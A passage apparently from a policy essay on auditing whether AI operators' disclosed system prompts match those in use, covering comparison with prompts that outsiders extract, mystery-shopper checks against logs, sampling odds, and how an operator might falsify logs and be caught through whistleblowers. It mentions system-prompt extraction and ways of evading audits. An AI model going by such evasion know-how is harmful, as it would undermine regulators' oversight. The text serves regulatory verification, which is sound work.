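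A regulator also has to verify that the disclosed text is the one in use. Chan suggests comparing the prompts that companies submit with those that outsiders have extracted. This takes little effort, but a mismatch may only mean that the extraction was incomplete or out of date. For a stronger check, inspectors could use the product as ordinary customers, note the time of each conversation, require the operator to produce everything the model received, and then compare that text with the log entry for the same time.

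Inspectors' choice of questions matters more than the number of checks they make. If an unlogged instruction affected 5% of conversations, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If it affected one in a thousand, as an instruction about lost phones might, their chance would be about 6%. They would do better to ask about subjects on which the operator's interests conflict with its customers', such as refunds, cancellations and complaints.

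An operator could still falsify both the log and the text it gives to inspectors. Inspectors might detect this by running the model with the supplied text, if the answers differed clearly from those customers received. The operator would also need help from engineers, who could report the falsification. The America First Policy Institute wants legal protection and possibly rewards for whistleblowers, and Anthropic's proposal would make a named corporate officer responsible for carrying out a company's safety framework. If these measures covered prompts, they would give employees a reason to refuse to keep a false record.
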